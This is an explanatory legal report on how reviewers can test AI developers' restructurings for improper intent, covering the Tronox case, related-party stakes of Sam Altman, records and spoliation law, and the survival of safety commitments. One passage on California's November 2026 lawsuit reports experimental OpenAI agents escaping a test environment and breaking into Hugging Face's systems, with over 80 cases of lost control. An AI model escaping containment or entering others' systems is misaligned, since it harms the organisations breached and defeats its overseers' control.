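- In April 2005 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded $179 million for one site. Within days a draft agreement contained a new clause making Tronox reimburse Kerr-McGee for such costs.
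- Managers told Lehman to delete the words "Complicated under bankruptcy scenario" from a presentation to the board. Three executives later said they could not remember why.
- The chief executive first testified that the liabilities had played no role, then accepted that he had wanted as clean a separation from them as possible.

Five badges supported this conclusion. Kerr-McGee had transferred property to affiliates, kept control of it, barely disclosed the 2002 transfer, faced legal claims beforehand and moved substantially all its assets. Gropper considered price and solvency separately and found against Kerr-McGee on both. The creditors' expert calculated that the Tronox companies had given up about $17 billion and received $2.6 billion. The other four badges did not apply.

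Kerr-McGee also damaged its credibility by telling different audiences different things. To satisfy bondholders in 2002, it said it had moved substantially all its assets out of the old company. In court it argued that the pigment business left behind was worth more than $1 billion. Gropper observed that if the second claim was true, the first had been false. A reviewer can similarly compare what an AI developer tells lenders, investors and an attorney general about the same assets.

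### Why Kerr-McGee's explanations failed

Under Oklahoma law, Kerr-McGee then had to show a "legitimate supervening purpose". It argued that analysts undervalued a company that combined oil with chemicals, and that two separate companies would be worth more. The judge accepted this as a sound reason to separate the businesses, but Kerr-McGee never gave a business reason for making a pigment maker take on the liabilities of uranium mines and petrol stations.

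Its managers also said they had believed in Tronox's future. The judge found no analysis from the time showing that Tronox could bear the liabilities. The audit firm had asked only whether Tronox would survive for one year. A separate solvency opinion relied on the managers' own unverified figure for contingent liabilities. Neither review addressed the long-term liabilities that later caused the company to fail.

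Kerr-McGee's last defence, citing *Lippe v. Bairnco* (2003), was that companies may try to limit their liabilities. In that case Keene, a company with asbestos liabilities, had sold businesses to affiliates. The court dismissed the challenge because Keene had received fair value, relied on outside opinions and kept the money within its creditors' reach. Keene's worry about future claims did not by itself make the sales improper.

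The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge Says Anadarko Kerr-McGee Are Liable for Tronox Spinoff* put possible damages at $5.15 billion to $14.2 billion. The parties settled for about $5 billion several months later, according to JD Supra's *Tronox the Weed That Choked a Flower*.

*Tronox* would apply most directly to a developer that already faced large claims and separated its models from them. Kerr-McGee had been paying for its old pollution for years, so its managers knew roughly how much liability they were leaving behind. A developer that nobody has sued could argue more plausibly that it did not expect to hinder creditors. That argument would weaken if the developer had estimated the cost of future injuries in its own forecasts.

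A promise to test a model before release falls outside voidable transfer law unless breaking it gives someone a claim for money. A reviewer investigating a lost safety commitment can still infer intent from indicators, as a court would, but may need a different law to get a remedy.

### How indicators combine

Several weak indicators can add up to a strong case, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. The value of each depends on how much more often it appears in improper deals than in proper ones. For example, an indicator found in 60% of improper deals and 20% of proper ones has a likelihood ratio of 3, while one equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them.

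As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one in ten transfers of this kind is improper. The odds of impropriety are then 1 to 9 before the reviewer looks at any evidence, and each indicator multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds that the transfer is improper | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The price was low | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
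| The buyer was an affiliate | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The group's published accounts did not mention the sale | 2 | 12 to 9 | 57% |

The last two indicators may have a single cause. Consolidated accounts normally leave out transfers within a group, so if the buyer is an affiliate, the missing disclosure is expected. Counting only one of the two indicators makes the odds of improper intent 6 to 9 and lowers the probability from 57% to 40%, so the same facts lead to the conclusion "probably proper" instead of "probably improper".

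Evidence of a proper purpose has a ratio below 1. If the developer had obtained an independent valuation, and such valuations were half as common in improper deals as in proper ones, the 57% would also fall to 40%. The starting odds matter just as much. If only one transfer in a hundred were improper, all three indicators together would raise the probability to only about 11%.

Courts weigh the evidence as a whole rather than calculating this way, and nobody has reliable statistics on how often each badge appears in proper and improper restructurings. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction after the prosecutor had multiplied probabilities that had no evidence behind them and treated related characteristics as independent. A reviewer can use the illustration as a reminder to look for innocent explanations and shared causes, but should not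 report a percentage.

### What counts as an improper purpose

The same indicators can support different accusations because each law addresses a different purpose. Full disclosure or a fair price can rebut one accusation but not another.

| Law | Improper purpose | Does disclosure answer it? | Does a fair price answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voidable transfers | Hindering, delaying or defrauding creditors | No | Not always, though a buyer who also acted in good faith has a defence |
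| Charity law | Using charitable assets for private benefit | No, the charity must still get a fair deal | Often |
| Securities fraud | Deceiving investors knowingly or recklessly | Usually, if it is complete | No, if the company lied about the deal |
| Merger control | Avoiding a required filing | No, only the filing itself will do | No |

Charity law often does not require proof of a bad motive. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes an insider who receives more from a charity than they give in return, regardless of intent. Treasury regulations presume a deal is fair if people without a conflict approved it in advance, used data on comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time.

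In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors suing for securities fraud under Rule 10b-5 must prove intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept recklessness. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts alleged in the complaint must support an inference of intent at least as compelling as any innocent explanation, so investors have to address those explanations when they file.

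Merger control has the narrowest test, because Rule 801.90 concerns only attempts to avoid a filing. A buyer could believe that a deal would benefit everyone and still break the rule.

### Sam Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

These indicators are harder to apply to the related-party transactions disclosed during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the available evidence is incomplete. A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its directors, officers or owners, or a business in which one of them holds a stake. On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court a document listing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* reported that these stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025.

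Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, accounted for $1.7 billion. The payments company Stripe accounted for $633 million and Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs, for $258 million. Musk's side questioned Altman about three deals in particular.

| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Deal with OpenAI | Evidence in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future energy supplies, with a larger deal under discussion in 2026 | Altman asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal; he said he was recused on both sides and did not sign |
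| Cerebras, a chip maker | $3.2 million | A computing contract worth about $10 billion | Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the stake |
| Reddit | None; he had sold a holding worth over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | A content partnership in May 2024 | Musk's lawyer alleged an "obvious conflict"; Altman said other people were in the room and the board would approve the final terms |

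OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his interests in other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. Altman rejects Musk's claims, which include breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. No court has found wrongdoing in these dealings.

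The useful factors among the eleven are whether an insider was involved, whether the insider disclosed their interest, and whether OpenAI got fair value. Most of the eleven do not fit because Musk does not accuse OpenAI of moving assets away from its creditors.

All three companies had a link to an insider, but the size of the insider's stake matters more than that of the contract. A 10% rise in Helion's value would have been worth about $170 million to Altman. The same rise at Cerebras would have been worth about $320,000, so its $10 billion contract is weak evidence of a personal motive.

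Altman also has no direct shares in OpenAI, though Boursorama's *OpenAI*, an AFP report in French, says he has an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator. Suppose a developer overpays a supplier by $100 million. An executive who owns 30% of the supplier and none of the developer gains about $30 million and bears none of the loss. A charity that owns 26% of the developer bears about $26 million of the loss. Critics worry about such stakes for this reason, but the example is not evidence that OpenAI overpaid anyone.

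There are innocent explanations for the overlap. Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, years before OpenAI made a deal with it. He has invested in many start-ups, and a developer that needs enormous amounts of power and computing will talk to many suppliers. His career as an investor helps to explain the overlap for all nine companies, so they are not independent indicators.

Taylor's evidence suggests that Altman disclosed his stakes to the board, which would favour him, although critics of the recapitalization have questioned Taylor's independence. Minutes and emails could show when Altman disclosed each stake and whether the directors knew its size. Disclosure to the board would not settle whether OpenAI had told its investors enough.

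Recusal is good evidence of a proper process, but an executive who proposes and praises a deal before recusing themselves has already influenced the outcome. Section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, as amended in 2025, protects an interested executive's deal if disinterested directors approve it knowing the material facts, including the executive's part in initiating or negotiating it. A reviewer could apply that standard to any larger Helion deal by checking what the directors knew about Altman's approach in 2022.

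The public evidence is weakest on price. Helion had no revenue and had not built a commercial power plant, so there was no ordinary market rate for its electricity. A reviewer would need the contract, a record of any payments OpenAI had to make before receiving power, and the offers OpenAI considered from other suppliers. Without these, the reviewer can see a large conflict of interest and some safeguards, but cannot tell whether the Helion dealings left OpenAI worse off.

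Later claims about Helion need checking against better sources. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese retelling of American press reports, says that Altman once wanted OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion but gave up after internal objections. If the records confirmed this, they would be evidence that Altman had a conflict and that the objections worked as a control. The article also says that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, including Microsoft. If so, knowing only that OpenAI paid a related party does little to show whether the payment was suspicious or routine.

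### The House inquiry and the letter from ten attorneys general

The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May, saying it was investigating whether people use nonprofits' investments in for-profit companies to inflate those companies' valuations. It asked for documents on OpenAI's governance and a briefing from a senior executive. The findings could lead to new legislation on conflicts of interest and audits, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. However, a congressional committee cannot rule that anyone broke the law.

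The committee's theory depends on which entity paid. OpenAI's nonprofit does not run the business, and a contract to buy power or chips is a purchase, not an investment of donated money. The committee would first need to establish whether any charitable funds went to companies in which Altman had a stake. If the for-profit overpaid for a purchase, that could still harm the nonprofit as a shareholder, but it is a different complaint from the misuse of charitable funds.

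The Republican attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia wrote to the SEC on 12 May. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had reviewed the recapitalization, did not sign. The ten said they had an interest because their states' pension funds and residents might invest in OpenAI after it lists.

The letter accuses Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. This is an allegation, and the SEC declined to comment on it. The attorneys general asked for disclosure of:

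- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that deal with OpenAI or may do so
- every deal he sought for those companies, and how OpenAI's board reviewed it
- the board's findings about his candour when it removed him in November 2023, and what OpenAI had done since
- the rules that would govern his conflicts after a listing

The two letters should not count as independent evidence because, according to Hindustan Times, both cite the same Wall Street Journal reporting. Musk, as a competitor, also has a commercial interest in the dispute. The trial exhibit is better evidence of what Altman owned, and Altman's testimony is direct evidence of how he explains his role.

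The attorneys general would find answers to some of their questions in a public prospectus. The SEC's related-party rules (Item 404 of Regulation S-K) cover most deals above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. Companies must give the approximate value of that interest and describe how they review such deals. A 2027 prospectus would have to cover the Helion and Reddit agreements of 2024, but not Altman's first approach to the board about Helion in late 2022.

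## Proving a case when records are missing or withheld

OpenAI holds the records that could settle the questions about Sam Altman's stakes, and other developers control most of the evidence about their own restructurings. If a record is missing, a reviewer should first find out why, because the law treats a deleted message differently from a meeting where nobody took minutes.

| Situation | Main legal tool | Limit |
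|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the record | Question witnesses under oath; ask for drafts and messages | No penalty unless a law or contract required the record |
| Someone deleted it | Court sanctions for destroying or losing evidence | The company must have had a duty to keep it; the harshest sanctions usually require proof of intent |
| It is privileged | Demand a list of withheld documents and challenge weak claims | Genuine legal advice usually stays secret |
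| Another entity or country holds it | Order the company to obtain it, or subpoena the holder | The company may have no right to obtain it; foreign law may forbid disclosure |
| The company refuses to hand it over | Ask a court to enforce the subpoena | Enforcement takes time, and the court may narrow the demand |

### Records that nobody made

If a company never made a record, the reviewer has to question people instead. In a federal lawsuit, Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party name topics for questioning, and the company must then send a witness who can testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out about them. The rule prevents a company from sending someone who knows nothing, but it doesn't help when everyone claims to have forgotten, as three Kerr-McGee executives did in the *Tronox* case.

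Section 142 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires an officer to record the proceedings of directors' meetings, so missing minutes of a formal meeting suggest a breach. Officers have no such duty to record an informal conversation between two executives.

Under section 412 of California's Evidence Code, judges and juries should view evidence with distrust if the party offering it could have produced stronger evidence. This rule might apply if a developer's chief executive testified from memory about a valuation but the company did not produce the valuer's report.

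### Deleted messages and Rule 37(e)

Spoliation is the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In federal court, Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic records. A judge works through these steps:

1. **Was there a duty to keep the information?** The duty begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A company may delete old messages routinely before then.
2. **Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?** The rule does not demand perfection. A flood that destroys a well-run server does not count.
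3. **Can the other side get it elsewhere?** If a recipient still has the message, the rule provides no sanction.
4. **Did the loss harm the other side's case?** If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss.
5. **Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?** Only then can the judge order an adverse inference, which allows or requires the jury to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. The judge can also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

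The fifth step requires intent because an adverse inference relies on the assumption that someone who deliberately destroys a message probably feared what it contained. Forgetting to turn off automatic deletion may destroy helpful and harmful messages alike, so the loss reveals nothing about their content. Some courts used to allow the inference for negligence, following the Second Circuit's decision in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), but the committee that drafted the 2015 version of the rule rejected that approach.

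Suppose a developer's chat system deletes messages after 30 days, and on 1 June an attorney general threatens to sue over a restructuring. Messages deleted in April cause no problem if nobody could have foreseen a suit by then. If the developer forgets to change the setting in June, a judge can order measures to cure the harm from the lost messages. If an executive tells the deal team to keep using disappearing messages because of the threatened suit, the judge has strong evidence of intent.

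Google, which trains the Gemini models, has faced disputes over deleted chats in cases that did not concern AI. Its system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours by default, and Google let employees decide whether to save them during litigation. In a lawsuit by the game company Epic, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to withhold the chats from the other side. He told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic. In the government's case about Google's search engine, a different judge criticized the same practice in 2024 but imposed no sanctions, because sanctions would not have changed his conclusions on liability.

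A court can also order a party to preserve records. In May 2025, in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this would override its users' privacy choices. Its duty to keep new data under the order ended that September. The order covered customers' conversations, but a court could use the same kind of order to preserve executives' messages about a restructuring.

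Under section 413 of California's Evidence Code, a judge or jury may consider a party's "willful suppression of evidence" when deciding what to infer. The standard jury instruction allows jurors to decide that evidence a party intentionally concealed or destroyed would have been unfavourable to it. State law also protects companies from sanctions for electronic records lost through routine, good-faith operation of their systems. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), an appeals court held that this protection does not apply once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely.

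### Privileged and confidential records

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A director can refuse to reveal what a lawyer advised about moving model weights, but must still testify about when the company moved them. A reviewer should ask for a privilege log, which lists each withheld document's date, author, recipients and general subject. The log can show that executives consulted lawyers weeks before they claim to have thought of the deal.

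The crime-fraud exception removes attorney-client privilege if a client used a lawyer's services to commit or plan a crime or fraud. A federal judge can read the disputed documents privately once the challenger shows good reason to think they may reveal evidence of this. California's courts have less freedom to do so. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that a judge could not order a company to reveal a lawyer's opinion letter to decide whether it was privileged. Section 913 of California's Evidence Code also forbids any inference from a valid privilege claim.

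A restructuring can change who controls a company's attorney-client privilege. In *Great Hill Equity Partners v. SIG Growth Equity Fund* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a merger passes the target's privilege to the surviving company unless the merger contract provides otherwise. In an asset sale, the seller generally keeps it. In bankruptcy, the trustee controls it, as the Supreme Court held in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985). If a developer transferred its best model and later went bankrupt, the trustee could therefore waive the privilege and reveal the company's legal advice about the transfer.

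Developers also object that records contain trade secrets or private information, but these are weaker grounds than privilege because courts often order production and limit who may see the material. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset to plaintiffs in a copyright case.

On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California largely rejected OpenAI's request to keep parts of several complaints sealed. The lawsuits concern ChatGPT's conversations with a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the judge allowed redactions only for weapons instructions and one name. OpenAI had cited a Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally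 asked the court for secrecy. A reviewer told that a foreign investigation prevents disclosure should ask to see a request for secrecy from the investigators.

### Records held by another company or country

In federal litigation, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, defines control as a legal right to obtain the documents on demand. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), it refused to make an American accounting firm obtain records from a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the American firm had no such right. A parent company can usually get its subsidiary's records, but a sister company may not be able to. If a restructuring moves files to another entity, the developer might truthfully say that it no longer has them and cannot demand them. The reviewer would then have to subpoena the new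 holder or add it to the lawsuit.

The reviewer must therefore find out which entity holds which records. Lawsuits against OpenAI show that outside descriptions of a company's structure can be unreliable. *Verified First Amended Complaint*, which Elon Musk filed before the recapitalization, lists a long chain of OpenAI companies, including OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026) and Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) both name OpCo and OpenAI Group PBC as separate defendants, but Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes Group PBC as the former OpCo. These descriptions cannot all be right. Certified records from Delaware's Division of Corporations would show whether one company became the other, but not which one stores the board's emails.

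A federal judge can order a party to produce records held abroad. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that litigants do not always have to use the slower procedure in the Hague Evidence Convention. The judge weighs how important the documents are, whether they are available elsewhere and the foreign country's interests. A state attorney general has much less power over a foreign company with no presence in the United States and may need help from that country's authorities.

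Another lawsuit may already have uncovered the same records, but courts do not automatically share them. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a magistrate judge refused OpenAI's request for material from a copyright case against Meta because OpenAI asked for more than its own case needed. A narrow request for a few named documents may have a better chance.

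### Enforcing an attorney general's subpoena

California's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses to comply, section 11187 of the Government Code lets the office petition the Superior Court, which orders the company to explain its refusal. Under *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the office must show that it has authority to investigate, that its demand is definite enough, and that the records are reasonably relevant. It does not need evidence that the company broke the law. If the company still refuses after the court orders it to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

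The main weakness of a subpoena is delay, because a company does not normally risk contempt until it disobeys a court order enforcing it. An incomplete answer can also be harder to challenge than a refusal, since the office must explain what is missing without having seen it. Precise demands help. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, Alabama's subpoena over OpenAI's July 2026 security incident defines the incident by two web pages as they existed on fixed dates in August. OpenAI could not change what the subpoena covered by editing its own page.

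### California's lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

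California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and by letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up related profits. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

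In its complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the state, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The office also said that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

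OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He also said it had published technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

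Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can give frank briefings and still produce few documents. OpenAI did tell the office about more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing. A court could settle the dispute by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI produced and examining its reasons for redactions. The state's passage on the subpoenas accuses OpenAI of withholding information, not destroying it, so the first remedy would be an order to produce the records.

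The suit relies on section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code, not on the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California in October 2025. A ruling for the state would therefore not by itself establish that OpenAI had broken the memorandum's conditions. Evidence from the suit could still matter under the memorandum, because Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact.

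No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK. On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no ruling. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before the public sees it.

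Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, Myrow reported. These demands do not prove wrongdoing, but they would make it hard for OpenAI to argue later that it had not foreseen a lawsuit. Whether a lawsuit was foreseeable is the first question under Rule 37(e).

### Shareholders' right to inspect records

Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. They need some credible evidence of possible wrongdoing but do not have to prove that it occurred. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, they can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

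Shareholders could sometimes use their right to inspect company records to get emails. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because Palantir had conducted important business by email and had not kept enough formal records. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to a list of mostly formal documents, including the charter, bylaws, board minutes, materials given to the board, recent annual accounts, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

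The amended section has two main exceptions. If the company lacks certain records, including minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might be emails. The court can also order it to produce other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary. A developer that keeps short, formal minutes may therefore protect its emails better than one that keeps no minutes.

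Since Anthropic's listing, anyone who buys its Class A shares can in principle demand to inspect its records. Concern about AI safety alone might not be a proper purpose, but investigating evidence that directors had ignored a legal duty could be. The right would not normally cover the internal records of Founder LLC, the founders' separate company. At OpenAI, a shareholder could ask for the questionnaires behind the board's disputed view that three directors were independent.

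### Rebuilding a decision from outside records

If the company's records are incomplete, other organizations may have copies of the missing documents or records of related events. State registries hold formation and merger certificates. Lenders keep loan amendments and usually file public notices of their claims on a borrower's property. Cloud providers have records of which customer account stored the model and when.

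Tax returns can show a reported price, but companies' returns are confidential and California's courts generally protect them from discovery. A charity's annual return, Form 990, is public and must list its related organizations and certain transactions with them. If the OpenAI Foundation's tax year ends in December and it took the longest automatic extension, its return covering the 2025 recapitalization was due on 16 November 2026. The return could show how the Foundation valued its shares, but not whether the exchange was fair.

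Private lawsuits can bring out records that regulators never saw. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of new evidence from Musk's trial against the company, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition had opposed the deal from the start, so a reviewer should read the exhibits and testimony directly rather than rely on its account of them.

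Former employees can explain what documents leave out. In March 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, to testify for six hours in a copyright case about OpenAI's training data, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Such witnesses may know a lot about early decisions, but Amodei now runs a competitor, so a reviewer would look for documents that support his account.

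Current employees can report what they have seen, but they risk their jobs. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees from retaliation for reporting certain dangers or violations, but only if they are responsible for managing serious safety risks. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects a wider group of employees who report suspected lawbreaking. In its subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI to name everyone who raised a safety concern. The names would help investigators find witnesses, but some employees might stay silent if they expected their employer to identify them to a state.

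A reviewer who receives documents from a whistleblower should set aside anything that looks like legal advice until a court or an independent lawyer has examined it. Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but it does not remove attorney-client privilege. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), California's Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of lawyers who had used an opponent's protected notes.

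Companies can also demand evidence from outside critics. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group that had criticized its restructuring, and asked about its funders and any contact with Musk. Encode's Nathan Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied that and said the subpoenas were related to the Musk lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. A reviewer should therefore not promise outside sources that their messages will stay private.

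### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer called Cedar moved its model weights to a sister company in early 2027. It has no minutes of the decision, and the transfer contract is "effective as of 1 January 2027". The reviewer wants to know when Cedar planned the transfer and whether it expected a lawsuit from people injured by the model.

| Date | Outside record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
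|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The sister company's formation certificate | The company did not exist on 1 January | Who owns it, or why they created it |
| 3 February | A lender's letter releasing its claim on the weights | Cedar was planning a transfer by then | That Cedar's board had approved it |
| 20 February | An employee's copy of a manager's message about moving the model "before the injury suit" | If genuine, that the manager expected a suit and connected it to the transfer | What the directors knew or wanted |
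| 26 February | The injured people's letter, with a delivery receipt | Cedar had written notice of their claim | That nobody expected it earlier |
| 4 March | The cloud provider's logs | The sister company's account received the weights | Who legally owned them, or whether Cedar kept a copy |
| 2028 | Cedar's tax return | The price Cedar reported | That the price was fair |

The sister company could not have received the weights on 1 January. The contract is therefore unreliable evidence of when the transfer happened, though it does not prove deceit, because companies sometimes use an earlier effective date for accounting. The lender's letter helps Cedar because it places the plan before the injured people's letter, but the manager's message supports the injured people, since Cedar may have expected their claim all along.

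These records support a finding that Cedar planned the transfer by early February and carried it out six days after receiving the claim. They do not establish whether the board approved the transfer or, if it did, why. The reviewer should question the manager and each director separately, and ask for their messages from early January to 4 March. If Cedar deleted some of those messages after 20 February, the manager's own words would make it hard for Cedar to argue that it could not have foreseen a lawsuit.

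### Preservation terms to demand before closing

An attorney general, lender or investor has the most leverage while the developer still needs its agreement. It should ask for these terms in writing:

- The developer stops automatic deletion for everyone working on the deal as soon as planning begins, and bans disappearing messages about it, including on personal phones.
- The directors record their decision, the alternatives they considered and their reasons before the deal closes.
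- One named company keeps a complete set of deal records, and the seller keeps a legal right to copies on demand.
- The developer keeps a digital fingerprint of each set of weights (a short code that changes if the file changes), along with access logs, test results and the safety policies in force at closing.
- The contract states who will control attorney-client privilege, and sets a deadline for privilege logs.
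- No employment or severance agreement prevents staff from speaking to regulators.
- These duties bind every later holder of the weights, and last until the deadlines for challenging the deal have passed and all investigations have ended.
- If the developer loses records that it agreed to keep, it must prove its version of the disputed events.

Rule 37(e) allows no adverse inference when a company loses electronic records through carelessness. A contract can fill this gap by making the developer bear the burden of proof however it lost the records, though usually only the parties to the contract can rely on that term.

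## Checking whether safety commitments survive

A safety commitment is a developer's promise about testing, securing, delaying or halting AI systems. If someone kept copies of the policies in force when the restructuring closed, a reviewer can compare them with what the developer does afterwards. But a restructuring can make a promise ineffective without changing its wording.

### Tracing each commitment

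A reviewer can trace the commitments in five steps:

1. List every commitment in force before the deal, including those in blog posts, government agreements and customer contracts.
2. Find out what makes each one binding: a voluntary policy, a contract, the company's charter or a statute.
3. Name the legal entity that the commitment binds, and check whether that entity still holds the model.
4. Find out who can change the commitment, and whether they have to tell anyone.
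5. Find out who can enforce it, and what a court could order.

The effect of a restructuring depends largely on the answer to the second step.

| What makes it binding | Recapitalization | Merger | Asset transfer | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | Continues until managers rewrite it | The new owner can keep or replace it | The model's new holder applies its own policy, if it has one | The seller keeps the policy but loses the staff; the buyer applies its own |
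| Contract | Normally continues, unless the other party had a right to end it | The surviving company takes it over, but its new parent does not | Binds the seller, and the buyer only if it agrees | Binds the seller, which may be unable to perform it |
| Charter | The new charter may leave it out | The new owner can usually amend it | Stays with the seller | Stays with the seller |
| Statute | Applies if the company still meets the definition | Applies as before; joining a larger group can add duties | Applies to the new holder only if it meets the definition | Applies to the buyer only if it meets the definition |

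Managers normally cannot change a charter alone, so a safety commitment in the charter is fairly secure from day to day. It is most at risk during a recapitalization, when lawyers may write a new charter.

OpenAI has commitments of all four kinds.

| OpenAI's commitment | What makes it binding | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, its main rules for testing and releasing models | Voluntary policy | OpenAI | Nobody directly, though a regulator can sue if OpenAI misled the public about it |
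| Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 | California's SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow it | OpenAI, if it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | California's attorney general |
| The Safety and Security Committee's approval right | Contract between the Foundation and the company | Both parties, who must send material changes to California's attorney general | The Foundation, and the attorney general through the memorandum |
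| Directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety | The company's charter | The company's board and shareholders, in some cases with the Foundation's approval | Shareholders, and the attorneys general through the agreed conditions |

The third step shows a gap in the California Attorney General's memorandum. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many of its promises concern what the company will do. If the company broke one, the state's claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, which would then have to use its control of the company to remedy the breach. An attorney general drafting similar terms should have the operating company sign them too.

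### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

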